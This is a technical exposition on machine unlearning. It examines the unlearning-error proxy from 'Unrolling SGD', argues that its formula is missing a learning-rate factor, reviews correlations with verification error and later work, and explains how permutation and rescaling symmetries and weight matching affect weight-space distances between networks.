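Suppose a run has a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, ends at a distance of 2 from its initial weights, and has an average largest singular value of 5. Then $\eta^2$ is 0.0001, the average movement per step is 0.002, and $(t^2 - t)/2$ is 499,500. Multiplying these three values by 5 gives an unlearning error of about 0.5.

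Every term in the formula comes from the original training run. The learning rate and the number of steps are settings, the distance needs only a saved copy of the initial weights, and the singular values come from Hessian-vector products. Thudi and colleagues compute the singular values with the PyHessian library and suggest doing so only every few steps to save time.

Because of steps 1 and 4, $e$ is no longer a bound and is better read as an estimate of scale. The curvature sum can be longer than the formula gives if a run's large gradients come early, or if its sharpest curvature coincides with its largest movement.

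The formula is zero when $t = 1$, because there is no later batch for the first one to influence. It is also zero when $\sigma_{avg} = 0$, because the loss then has no curvature and each batch's gradient does not depend on the weights. Single-gradient unlearning is exact in both cases.

### A missing factor of the learning rate

Step 1 contains a mistake. The weights move by $\eta$ times each gradient, so $w_t - w_0$ is approximately $-\eta$ times the sum of the gradients, and not the sum itself. The sum of the first $i$ gradients is therefore about

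$$-\frac{i}{t} \cdot \frac{w_t - w_0}{\eta}$$

The minus sign makes no difference to a length, but the division by $\eta$ does. It cancels one of the two factors in $\eta^2$ and leaves

$$e_{corrected} = \eta \cdot \frac{\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_2}{t} \cdot \sigma_{avg} \cdot \frac{t^2 - t}{2}$$

The example above then gives about 50 instead of 0.5.

The same holds in the one-weight model. With a learning rate of 0.01, the true length of the curvature sum is 0.000399 for the order 1, 2, 3 and 0.000797 for the order 3, 2, 1, an average of 0.000598. For these two orders, the corrected formula gives 0.000596 and 0.000592, while the original formula gives 0.000006 for both.

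A second check doesn't require calculating the curvature sum. Multiplying the loss by 10 and dividing the learning rate by 10 leaves every update unchanged, so the run passes through the same weights. The singular values become 10 times as large, but $\eta \cdot \sigma_{avg}$ stays the same, so the corrected formula gives the same value as before. The original formula gives a tenth of its earlier value, even though the run is identical.

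Thudi and colleagues keep $\eta^2$ in the bound and in the definition of $e$, and they cite that definition when describing how they computed $e$ in their experiments. If every run uses the same learning rate, this mistake changes all the values by the same factor, so rankings and correlations stay the same. When they compared 160 training setups, they varied the amount of training, the batch size, the strength of a penalty and the architecture, and did not list the learning rate among the changes.

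The correction can reverse comparisons between runs with different learning rates. For example, two runs might both end at a distance of 2 from their initial weights, with an average singular value of 5. One uses a learning rate of 0.1 for 1,000 steps, and the other uses 0.01 for 20,000 steps. The original formula gives 50 for the first and 10 for the second, so the second looks easier to unlearn from. The corrected formula gives 500 and 1,000, so the first looks easier.

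The corrected value also shows a weakness in keeping only the $\eta^2$ terms. In the 1,000-step example, a correction of 50 is 25 times as long as the whole path from the initial to the final weights. Thudi drops the higher-order terms because $\eta$ is usually 0.1 or less, which makes each term smaller with each further power, but the number of terms also grows with each power. If the curvature is the same at every step, the $\eta^3$ terms are about $\eta \sigma t / 3$ times as large as the $\eta^2$ terms, which is 17 times in this example. They have the opposite sign, and much of the series cancels. The expansion is reliable only when $\eta \sigma t$ is well below 1, and here it is 50. So neither 0.5 nor 50 is a good guess at the distance that unlearning will leave in such a run. At most, $e$ could be useful there as a relative score that tends to rise and fall with the verification error,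 and experiments would have to test whether it does.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula for the unlearning error includes neither the deleted point nor the unlearned weights. For a given training run, it therefore gives the same value whether the deleted point is an ordinary photograph of a cat or a mislabelled one that distorted the whole run. The value is also the same for every unlearning method, including one that does nothing. The main attraction of the measure is that a developer can calculate it before anyone requests a deletion. However, it can only be used to compare training runs, not to choose between two methods on the same model or to check whether a particular deletion worked.

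The unlearning error also covers much more than a deletion has to remove. Single-gradient unlearning fails to remove the products that involve the deleted point, but the formula estimates the combined length of all the products in the run. A run of 1,000 steps has 499,500 products, and only 999 involve the batch where the point first appears. If all the products had equal length and direction, those 999 would contribute 0.1 to the corrected total of 50. Their share is $2/t$, so it shrinks as training gets longer, while $e$ grows roughly in proportion to $t$ if the other factors stay fixed.

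The formula for the unlearning error multiplies the distance between the initial weights and the original model's weights, before any unlearning, by the curvature, the learning rate and the number of steps. Some accounts mention only the distance. Chang and Khanna write that the definition directly uses the difference in weight space, and one survey describes the measure as the ℓ2 distance between the weights after approximate unlearning and the initial weights. Under the survey's definition, a method that reset the model to its initial weights would score a perfect 0, even though it would also erase what the model had learned from the retain set.

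The distance term suggests that unlearning should be easier if training keeps the weights closer to their starting point. Thudi and colleagues first tried the usual penalty on large weights, but it gave no consistent benefit and in most cases raised the unlearning error. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 epochs of earlier training, $e$ was 161 without the penalty, 421 with a strength of 0.01 and 87 with a strength of 0.1. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, so it need not keep them close to their non-zero initial values. This led them to design the penalty on the model's outputs that they used on DistilBERT.

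The derivation also assumes plain SGD with a constant learning rate. "Unrolling SGD" started with a ResNet-18 implementation that reaches 93% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, then removed its learning-rate schedule, momentum (which carries part of each update into the next) and data augmentation (which trains on altered copies of each image). The baseline model reached 77% after 11 epochs. The formula does not cover Adam, which most developers of large language models use and which rescales the update for each weight according to its past gradients.

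## How well does the unlearning error track the verification error?

If the unlearning error $e$ works as a relative score, runs with a higher $e$ should also have a higher verification error $v$. Thudi and colleagues tested this by computing both for many runs and reporting the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they show no linear trend. They measured $v$ with the procedure described earlier, which skips a single batch, and computed $e$ over the same stretch of training. The "initial weights" in the formula are therefore the saved checkpoint's weights, even when the model had already trained for 80 epochs.

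### The correlations

| What varied | Model and data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Training length, from a random start | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.934 |
| Training length, after 80 epochs of earlier training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.967 |
| Strength of the penalty on outputs | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 |
| Strength of the penalty on outputs | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| Strength of the penalty on outputs | DistilBERT, IMDb film reviews | 0.998 |
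| Many settings at once | ResNet-18 and VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 |
| Many settings at once | ResNet-18 and VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 0.88 |
| Many settings, with amnesiac unlearning | Image classifiers, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 |
| Many settings, with amnesiac unlearning | Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 |

Each of the first two rows covers one training setup over five epochs, with both errors computed at least every few hundred updates. The two "many settings" rows cover 160 setups, which differ in the amount of earlier training (10 to 80 epochs), batch size (32, 64 or 128), penalty strength and architecture. They also differ in the number of examples used to estimate the Hessian. That number affects $e$ but not $v$, which involves no Hessian, so it adds some scatter unrelated to unlearning. The amnesiac rows cover 104 setups.

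Thudi and colleagues conclude that $e$ is a good proxy for $v$ and that researchers could use it to compare how well different architectures unlearn. Based on the squared correlations, a straight line accounts for about 81% of the variation across the 160 setups on CIFAR-10 and 66% for VGG-19 as the penalty varies.

### The standard deviation loss

The penalty in these experiments is the authors' own proposal for making models easier to unlearn from. They add it to the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, which falls as the model gives the correct class a higher probability:

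$$\mathcal{L}_{SD} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \gamma \sqrt{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big(M(x)_i - \mu\big)^2}$$

Here $c$ is the number of classes, $M(x)_i$ is the model's output for class $i$ on input $x$, $\mu$ is the average of the outputs, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the standard deviation of the outputs.

Cross-entropy alone keeps falling as the gap between the correct output and the others widens, so training can keep moving the weights indefinitely. The penalty grows with the gap, so adding it gives the loss a minimum at a finite gap, which the weights can reach by moving a shorter distance.

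Thudi and colleagues show this for a linear classifier with two outputs and one training example $x$, starting from weights that make the outputs equal. If the loss is lowest at a gap of $\epsilon$ between the outputs, the shortest change in the weights that produces this gap has length $\epsilon / (\sqrt{2}\,\lVert x \rVert_2)$. For $\gamma$ below 1, the gap is $\epsilon = \ln(2/\gamma - 1)$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ the gap is 2.9 and the model gives the correct class a probability of 95%, while with $\gamma = 0.5$ the gap is 1.1 and the probability is 75%. When $\gamma$ is 1 or more, the best gap is zero, so the starting weights already minimize the loss.

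The same calculation with ten classes puts that cut-off at $\gamma = 3$, but ResNet-18 reached 68% to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\gamma$ between 5 and 15. Thudi and colleagues describe $M(x)$ as raw outputs in one place and as probabilities in another. A penalty on the probabilities would fit these results better, because the loss at $\gamma = 5$ would then be lowest when the model gives the correct class a probability of 60%.

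The penalty lowers $e$ at some cost in accuracy. These are the results on CIFAR-10 after 10 epochs of earlier training, with $e$ measured over one more epoch:

| $\gamma$ | $e$, ResNet-18 | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | $e$, VGG-19 | Accuracy, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132.5 | 77.1% | 141.7 | 77.7% |
| 1 | 101.8 | 74.5% | 123.2 | 76.8% |
| 5 | 98.3 | 73.2% | 113.3 | 77.2% |
| 10 | 90.7 | 69.1% | 107.9 | 74.1% |
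| 15 | 86.2 | 68.5% | 78.8 | 65.3% |
| 20 | 11.5 | 34.7% | 27.9 | 31.2% |

At $\gamma = 5$, $e$ falls by 26% for ResNet-18 and accuracy drops by 3.9 points, although the authors describe the drop as less than 3 points. For VGG-19, $e$ falls by 20% and accuracy drops by half a point. The benefit also fades with longer training. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 after 50 epochs, $e$ was 221 without the penalty and between 225 and 256 with it, across all the strengths they tried. The authors argue that this is because a model close to its final weights has little movement left to reduce.

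### The DistilBERT runs

Thudi and colleagues give $v$ only as points on graphs for the image models, but they print both errors for DistilBERT, so we can compare their sizes. They trained DistilBERT on the reviews for three epochs and measured the errors over one more. The rows are ordered from no penalty to the strongest penalty.

| $e$ | $v$ | $e / v$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.10 | 4.35 | 19.6 | 92.1% |
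| 85.89 | 4.27 | 20.1 | 92.5% |
| 71.73 | 3.43 | 20.9 | 92.4% |
| 31.98 | 1.57 | 20.4 | 92.7% |
| 8.91 | 0.57 | 15.6 | 92.1% |
| 5.60 | 0.43 | 13.0 | 87.2% |
| 2.57 | 0.48 | 5.4 | 85.0% |

The correlation of 0.998 is compatible with an $e$ that is 20 times too large, because correlation ignores both scale and intercept. The best-fitting line is roughly $v = 0.19 + 0.047e$, so a run with an $e$ of zero would still have a predicted distance of 0.19. Correcting the missing learning-rate factor would divide every $e$ by a number well below 1, which would make the mismatch in scale worse.

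The ratio is nearly constant over the first four rows, so a run with half the $e$ has about half the $v$. The ratio then falls to about 5. Between the last two rows, $e$ drops by more than half while $v$ rises from 0.43 to 0.48. The rise may be chance, since the table has one value per setting and no measure of spread. Either way, $e$ can rank runs that differ a lot, but a developer who needed $v$ below 0.5 could not tell from $e$ whether a run qualified.

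### What drives both errors

Both errors rise with training length. Over a run that starts at zero, two steadily rising quantities will correlate strongly even if their curves have different shapes. For example, the correlation between the step number and its square is 0.968 over such a run, almost the same as the 0.967 in the table. The step number might therefore have predicted $v$ about as well as $e$ did, but the authors don't report that comparison.

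The penalty experiments keep the number of steps fixed, so changes in $e$ come mainly from how far the weights move. In the ResNet-18 runs where Thudi and colleagues tracked the parts of $e$ separately, the penalty left the average singular value almost unchanged after the first part of training but greatly reduced the movement of the weights. The changes in $e$ therefore come almost entirely from the factor $\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_2$. But less movement lowers $v$ simply because, if the original run and the retraining run both stay close to their shared checkpoint, they also stay close to each other. In the extreme case of a learning rate of zero, both errors are zero, but this agreement is not evidence about unlearning. The theory adds curvature to the distance, and these experiments barely test that addition.

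Models that hardly learned may also inflate the correlations. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, after 10 to 50 epochs of earlier training, the strongest penalty gives an $e$ between 8 and 17 and an accuracy of 35% to 41%, while every weaker penalty leaves $e$ at 76 or more. A few points far from the rest strongly influence a Pearson correlation, and nobody would deploy models this inaccurate.

Thudi and colleagues derived $e$ for single-gradient unlearning, but it tracks $v$ about as well for amnesiac unlearning. This could mean that the proxy generalizes, or only that neither method changes the model much. Each corrects for one batch out of thousands, while that batch makes the original and retrained models drift apart for the rest of training. If this drift makes up most of $v$, then $e$ would correlate with $v$ just as well for a method that did nothing. Checking this requires the distance between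 the original and retrained models before unlearning. Wu and colleagues reported that baseline for DeltaGrad, but *Unrolling SGD* doesn't include it.

### What the test conditions leave out

Because the original and retraining runs share a checkpoint and a batch order, the correlations don't include variation between random seeds. They also don't show whether $e$ predicts the distance to a model that never trained on the deleted data. Even the run from a random start lasts five epochs and skips only the first batch, so the "retrained" model trains on those images from the second epoch onwards. DistilBERT had trained on the skipped reviews three times.

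The evaluation uses the gradient at the final weights, and applying this gradient barely changes a model that already fits the batch well. This is another reason to suspect that $v$ mostly measures the drift.

The image models were trained without a learning-rate schedule, momentum or data augmentation, any of which could weaken the correlation if used. With a schedule, the formula has no single learning rate to use. Momentum carries the deleted batch's gradient into later updates, and augmentation produces many altered copies of the deleted images. The authors point out that similar restrictions are common in training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect a model.

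### Later uses of the proxy

Replications of these experiments are hard to find, and researchers have mostly reused the formula in proofs. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends it to pruned networks. The paper uses "unlearning error" to mean the distance to the retrained model and treats the formula as a bound on that distance. Pruned weights stay at zero, so the bound falls as a network gets sparser. In tests on ResNet-18, approximate unlearning came closer to retraining in sparse networks, as judged by accuracy, membership inference and running time. These results support pruning before unlearning, but they don't show that $e$ tracks $v$.

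*The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar bound for "un-pruning", which updates the choice of pruned weights so that it no longer depends on deleted data. The paper supports the bound with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its un-pruned networks and ones retrained and pruned again, which grows with sparsity for most methods. However, other things equal, the bound shrinks with sparsity, because it depends on how far the surviving weights move, and fewer weights survive. The divergence of the original network, without un-pruning, also rises from 19.06 at 40% sparsity to 21.79 at 95%. So these results don't confirm the bound, and if anything they trend in the opposite direction.

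Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, reject $e$ as a general measure of unlearning. They object that Thudi's team used it only as something to minimise during training, and that its strong assumptions about randomness prevent its use with unlearning methods in general. The first objection is not quite fair, because the loss includes the standard deviation penalty rather than $e$ itself, and the team did use $e$ to score finished runs. The second is sound for the bounds that connect $v$ to exact unlearning. In a revised version of the paper with the same title, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) mention only the standard deviation loss in their review of unlearning methods. Andreou and colleagues included weight distance in their 2026 framework and measured it against an actual retrained model.

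Thudi and Nicolas Papernot, who co-wrote *Unrolling SGD*, have since worked on a different quantity that a developer can also estimate from one training run. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) compute a "privacy loss" for each training example from the size of its gradient at 35 checkpoints. For training with added noise, they prove that this number limits how much the distribution of final models changes when the example is left out. Unlike $e$, the privacy loss therefore depends on the deleted point.

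They tested it on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using five forget sets of 1,000 images each with increasing average privacy loss. They then fine-tuned the original model on the retain set and counted the epochs until it came within 5% of a retrained model on measures such as forget-set accuracy and membership inference. Sets with a higher privacy loss took longer, including in ordinary training without added noise, where the proof does not apply. This test is better designed than the one for $e$ because the reference models never saw the forget set and the researchers averaged ten runs per configuration. But it measures how long fine-tuning takes to match a retrained model's behaviour, which reveals little about the distance between weights. The theory for whole forget sets is also weak. The group bounds they tried could not distinguish sets known to differ in difficulty, so they used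 the average of the individual losses instead.

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) uses signals inside the model to score each example before unlearning. Like the privacy loss, the score measures how difficult particular data is to unlearn.

*From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) comes closest among recent work to the original aim of estimating the distance to a retrained model without training one. It covers models whose loss has curvature of at least some positive constant $\mu$ everywhere, and so has a single minimum. If the gradient of the retain-set loss at the unlearned weights has length at most $g$, the retrained model lies at most $g/\mu$ away. In the earlier example of a model that is the mean of its data, the unlearned weight was 2.5 and the retrained one 2. With half the average squared difference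 as the loss, the gradient at 2.5 is 0.5 and the curvature is 1, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the verification error. Unlike $e$, this bound depends on the unlearned weights and can check a particular deletion. Deep networks have no such $\mu$, so the bound does not apply to the models on which Thudi and colleagues tested $e$.

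## How far apart can two models be that compute the same function?

Each hidden unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function, and passes the result to the next layer. The most common fixed function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Reordering the hidden units within a layer, along with their weights, does not change the network's output, but it can change the ℓ2 distance between its weights and another network's. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and still be far apart.

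### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a network takes a single number $x$ as input and has two hidden ReLU units. The first unit multiplies $x$ by 1 and the second by 3, and each then applies the ReLU. The output is 2 times the first result minus 1 times the second. For $x = 1$ the network gives $2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 3 = -1$, and for any negative $x$ it gives 0.

The list of weights is (1, 3, 2, −1), with the two input weights first. If we swap the units along with their input and output weights, the list becomes (3, 1, −1, 2). For $x = 1$ the output is $-1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1 = -1$, the same sum in a different order, and the two networks agree for every other input too.

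The weights differ by 2, 2, 3 and 3, so the ℓ2 distance between the two networks is $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. A network whose weights are all 0 outputs 0 for every input. Its distance from the original is the length of the original's weight vector, which is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. So by ℓ2 distance, this useless network is closer to the original than the network that computes the same function is.

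### The general rule

Write $W_1$ for the weights entering a hidden layer, with one row per unit, $b_1$ for the constants the units add to their sums, and $W_2$ for the weights leaving the layer, with one column per unit. A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and each column and 0 everywhere else, and multiplying by it reorders rows. The reordered network has the weights

$$W_1' = P W_1, \qquad b_1' = P b_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 P^\top$$

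The activation function $\sigma$, here the ReLU, acts on each unit separately, so reordering before it or after it gives the same result. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix, the second reordering undoes the first:

$$W_2 P^\top \sigma(P W_1 x + P b_1) = W_2 P^\top P\, \sigma(W_1 x + b_1) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$$

A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, which is 2 for the small network above and 3,628,800 for a layer of ten units. We can reorder each hidden layer independently, so the counts multiply. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) estimate roughly $10^{3500}$ orderings for three hidden layers of 512 units and $10^{55109}$ for the image classifier ResNet50. The same symmetry applies to the channels of a convolutional network and to the attention heads of a transformer, which are parallel copies of one calculation with separate weights. Reordering the heads,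 together with the matching parts of the matrix that combines their results, does not change the output.

Most of these orderings are far from the original. In a wide network whose weights average about 0, a random reordering pairs nearly every weight with an unrelated one, so the distance is about $\sqrt{2}$ times the norm of the weight vector.

A verification error of 0 guarantees identical outputs, but two models with identical outputs can also have a large verification error. Andreou and colleagues define their distance so that a larger value means worse unlearning, but an unlearning method could return the retrained model with its hidden units shuffled and get a very poor score.

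### Rescaling

ReLU networks have another symmetry. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so we can multiply a unit's input weights by 10 and divide its output weights by 10 without changing the network's output. In the small network, this changes the first unit's weights from 1 and 2 to 10 and 0.2, which moves the network a distance of about 9.2. With a factor of 1,000, the distance is about 999. Reordering cannot move a network further than twice the length of its weight vector, but rescaling has no such limit, so two ReLU networks that compute the same function can be any distance apart.

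Training rarely produces such lopsided units because the usual penalty on large weights grows with the sum of their squares, which is 5 for the unit with weights 1 and 2 and about 100 for the one with 10 and 0.2. But a developer can rescale a finished model on purpose, so a large distance from the original model doesn't prove forgetting either.

Ainsworth and colleagues mention other possible changes that preserve the function, such as moving a feature from one layer to another, and say it is unclear how important these changes are.

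### Aligning the networks before measuring

If unit order is the problem, we can look for the order in which the two networks are closest and measure the distance there:

$$d(w_A, w_B) = \min_{\pi} \lVert w_A - \pi(w_B) \rVert_2$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all reorderings of network B's hidden units. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment* that alignment gives a distance that does not depend on unit order. This distance is 0 between the small network and its swapped copy.

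Weight matching, one of three alignment methods in *Git Re-Basin*, searches for this order. Reordering does not change the length of a list of weights, so the smallest distance goes with the largest dot product between the two lists. The method works as follows:

1. Start with both networks in their existing order.
2. Pick one hidden layer. For each pair made of a unit from A and a unit from B, multiply their corresponding input weights, do the same for their output weights, and add everything up. The total is high when the two units have similar weights.
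3. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total score, and reorder B's layer to match. This is the linear assignment problem, the same task as assigning workers to jobs, and fast exact algorithms exist for it.
4. Do the same for the other hidden layers, and keep going round until no layer changes.

In the small network, A's units have the weights (1, 2) and (3, −1), and B's have (3, −1) and (1, 2). The scores add up to 1 + 1 = 2 in the current order and 5 + 10 = 15 after a swap, so the method swaps the units and finds the exact match.

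With one hidden layer, step 3 solves the whole problem. With two or more, the weights between two hidden layers have their rows in the order of one layer and their columns in the order of the other, so the best order for each layer depends on the order chosen for its neighbours. Trying every combination is impractical, since even two layers of ten units have about 13 trillion. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a constant factor.

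Their method avoids this difficulty by changing one layer at a time. It always stops, usually within seconds or a few minutes, but it can stop at an order that could be improved only by changing two layers at once. The distance it finds is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, likewise do not count a failed search in their own experiments as evidence that no good reordering exists.

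### How much distance does alignment remove?

Researchers developed weight matching mainly to study linear mode connectivity, the property of two models that the loss stays about level along the straight line between their weights. They measure it by the loss barrier:

$$B = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \Big[ L\big(\lambda w_A + (1-\lambda) w_B\big) - \lambda L(w_A) - (1-\lambda) L(w_B) \Big]$$

The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the linear interpolation of the losses at its two ends. The barrier between the small network and its swapped copy is high. Halfway between them, the input weights are 2 and 2 and the output weights are 0.5 and 0.5. This network outputs 2 for $x = 1$, although both ends output −1. If the correct answer is −1 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0 at both ends and 4.5 in the middle.

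Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, trained pairs of networks from different seeds and recorded the distance and the barrier. Their search algorithm optimises all layers at once. The figures are averages over five trials. An MLP is a plain network without convolutions.

| Network and data | Distance before matching | Distance after | Reduction | Barrier at the midpoint after matching |
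|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 0.035 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 0.167 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | −0.183 |
| MLP, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | −0.033 |

A negative barrier means that the averaged network has a lower loss than the two it came from. The pairs became almost linearly connected but stayed far apart, except for ResNet20, which kept a modest barrier. Unit order therefore seems to explain only part of the distance between independently trained networks, and only a small part for the two larger ones. The matching is approximate, so a better search might find closer orderings.

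Matching does not seem to work by bringing the networks close together. Ito and colleagues predicted the barrier from the gradient and curvature of the loss at the two ends, which should work if the ends are close. The prediction was 2.96 for VGG11, where the actual barrier was 0.035, and 7.5 for ResNet20, where it was 0.167. They also tried a method that ignores distance and searches for the reordering with the lowest loss at the midpoint. On VGG11 this reduced the barrier to 0.06, while the distance went from 799.5 to 799.8.

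Their explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into parts. Each part responds to one direction of the input and produces one direction of the output, and its singular value gives its strength. Networks trained from different seeds had almost the same singular values but unrelated directions. Matching mainly aligned the directions of the strongest parts, and the signals in the hidden layers lie mostly along those directions. The many weak parts stayed unaligned, which adds to the distance but has little effect on the output.

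For example, suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 1, and the same layer in another network multiplies them by 3 and −1. The distance between the layers is 2, and no reordering would reduce it, but they give nearly the same results if the second input is always close to 0. Similarly, the corner pixels of MNIST are black in every picture, so if the data represent black as 0, the weights that multiply those pixels have a gradient of 0. Without a penalty on large weights, SGD never moves them from their random starting values, so they stay different in networks trained from different seeds. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) treats such cases as approximate symmetries that depend on the data, because the weights give different functions in general but nearly the same function on the inputs the network receives.

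### Width, and cases where alignment fails

Weight matching connects wide networks better than narrow ones. Ainsworth and colleagues found that matching did not linearly connect pairs of standard-width VGG16 or ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10, but that the loss barrier fell to zero as they widened the networks. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. The researchers also constructed networks, without using SGD, that no reordering of units can connect.

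Wider networks were commonly thought to average better after reordering because they have more possible orderings, so a good one is more likely to exist. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) challenge this explanation. They averaged the weights of independently trained networks without reordering and found that the averaged network's accuracy rose steadily with width. For VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, the averaged network lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 7.0 after reordering by weight matching. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the losses were 2.7 and 5.1 points. These figures are averages over three merges and vary a lot. Randomly shuffling the units before averaging did no harm either.

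They explain that only a small share of the units in such wide networks is active, and that the active units of two networks rarely overlap, so the averaged network behaves like an ensemble of the two originals. This depends on a strong penalty on large weights, and the barriers returned when they lowered the penalty from 0.003 to 0.0001. A path without a barrier between two models therefore does not show that their units are in the same order or that their weights are close.

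Alignment can also fail. Navon and colleagues found that weight matching raised the barrier between VGG11 networks for CIFAR-10 from 1.27 to 1.56. In *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024) took two networks pretrained separately on the same large dataset, fine-tuned copies of them on different tasks, and tried to merge the results. Reordering the units helped only moderately, because the merged network's hidden units varied much less in their output than those of the originals. The merge worked well only after they also corrected the scale and average of those outputs. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network did not need realigning, since they stayed in one region of low loss.

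Another approach is to prevent the problem before training. In an ordinary layer, the random initial weights determine which unit learns which feature. Some architectures fix a subset of the weights at random values shared by every run, so the units differ from the start. Bürgin and colleagues show that independent runs can then learn the same feature in the same unit, but do not always do so. A unit with some of its inputs missing may recover the same information from related inputs, such as neighbouring pixels, and then the units remain interchangeable in practice.

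### When unit order matters in unlearning

The retrained model's starting weights mostly determine whether permutation symmetry affects an unlearning experiment. Most unlearning methods change the original model's weights only a little, so its units keep their order. The retrained model's units may or may not be in the same order.

In the experiments by Thudi and colleagues, the retrained model continues from a checkpoint of the original run, so its hidden units are very probably in the same order as the original model's. The logistic regression models in the DeltaGrad tests have no hidden units to reorder. But when a researcher retrains a deep network from a new random seed, the units take on their roles in a different order, and this affects the verification error however good the unlearning was.

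A retrained model with the same initial weights but a different order of examples lies between these cases. Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2024), in *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, tested how well training preserves the order of hidden units, using a network with 512 of them on MNIST. They trained one copy from some initial weights and others from the same weights with the units shuffled by 0 to 511 swaps, using different random batches for each copy. After training, they used matching to count the swaps needed to realign each pair. The count was almost the same as before training, and pairs that needed more swaps were further apart. This suggests that the initial weights fix the unit order and the choice of batches barely changes it.

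The result may not hold for larger networks. According to Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, small plain networks trained from the same initial weights usually reach the same region of low loss, while larger ones may be separated by a barrier of higher loss. Earlier work they cite found that two copies of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 had to share about the first 3% of training to end in the same region, and copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet about 20%. Changing the batch order from the first step could therefore produce a quite different model, even if its units stay in the same order.

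No unlearning study appears to align hidden units before measuring weight distance. The closest work is Cheng and Amiri's (2026) *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, which tested models along the straight line between unlearned and retrained weights. For most methods, scores on the forget set did not change smoothly along this line, even when the unlearned and retrained models were about equally useful on other tasks. Among the methods tested, only Negative Preference Optimization, which trains a model to treat the forgotten answers as undesirable, had a smooth path. Cheng and Amiri conclude that most approximate methods reach their results through different internal mechanisms from retraining.

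Their main text describes no alignment step, and without one a rough path could mean only that the two models' units are in a different order. This is less of a concern on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, where the usual reference model is the same pretrained language model fine-tuned without the forget set. The two models probably share their unit order, so a rough path is more likely to reflect a real difference between them. For an image classifier retrained from new random weights, the path would be hard to interpret.

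A smooth path would not settle the question either, because a path can be smooth on some measures and not on others. Cheng and Amiri also connected pairs of unlearned models by curves in weight space. For one method on a benchmark of news articles, the scores for forgetting and retained knowledge stayed steady along the curve, while a measure of privacy leakage swung between −100 and 100.

Researchers in other areas routinely align networks. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), which recovers from model weights how the training data changed over time, describes each hidden unit by its input and output weights, averages these descriptions over all seeds, and repeatedly matches every network to the average. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) uses weight matching to put networks into a common order before training a model that generates new weights.

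Unlearning researchers could do the same with little computation. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues found that a single reordering aligns two training runs at every stage, and also aligns one network with all the others in the same region of low loss. A researcher could therefore match the retrained model to the original once and use that reordering to score every unlearning method, except any that damages the model enough to push it out of the region. Xiao, Liu and Bamler suggest reporting both the distance after alignment and the number of swaps the alignment took. But if the networks resemble the VGG11 and ResNet20 pairs above, more than 90% of the distance between two seeds would remain after alignment.

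## How far apart are two models retrained on the same data?

The seed-to-seed distance is the ℓ2 distance between two models trained on the same data with different random choices. For the VGG11 and ResNet20 pairs described above, reordering the hidden units removed only about 7% of this distance. The rest also comes from random choices in training, so it separates two retrained models too. If the reference for an unlearning experiment is a model retrained from a new seed, the verification error includes the seed-to-seed distance even when the unlearning is perfect.

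### Sources of randomness

Training has sources of randomness besides the initial weights and the order of the examples. Data augmentation usually crops or flips an image at random each time it appears, and some networks use dropout, which switches off a random subset of units at each step. A researcher can repeat all of these random choices by fixing the seed.

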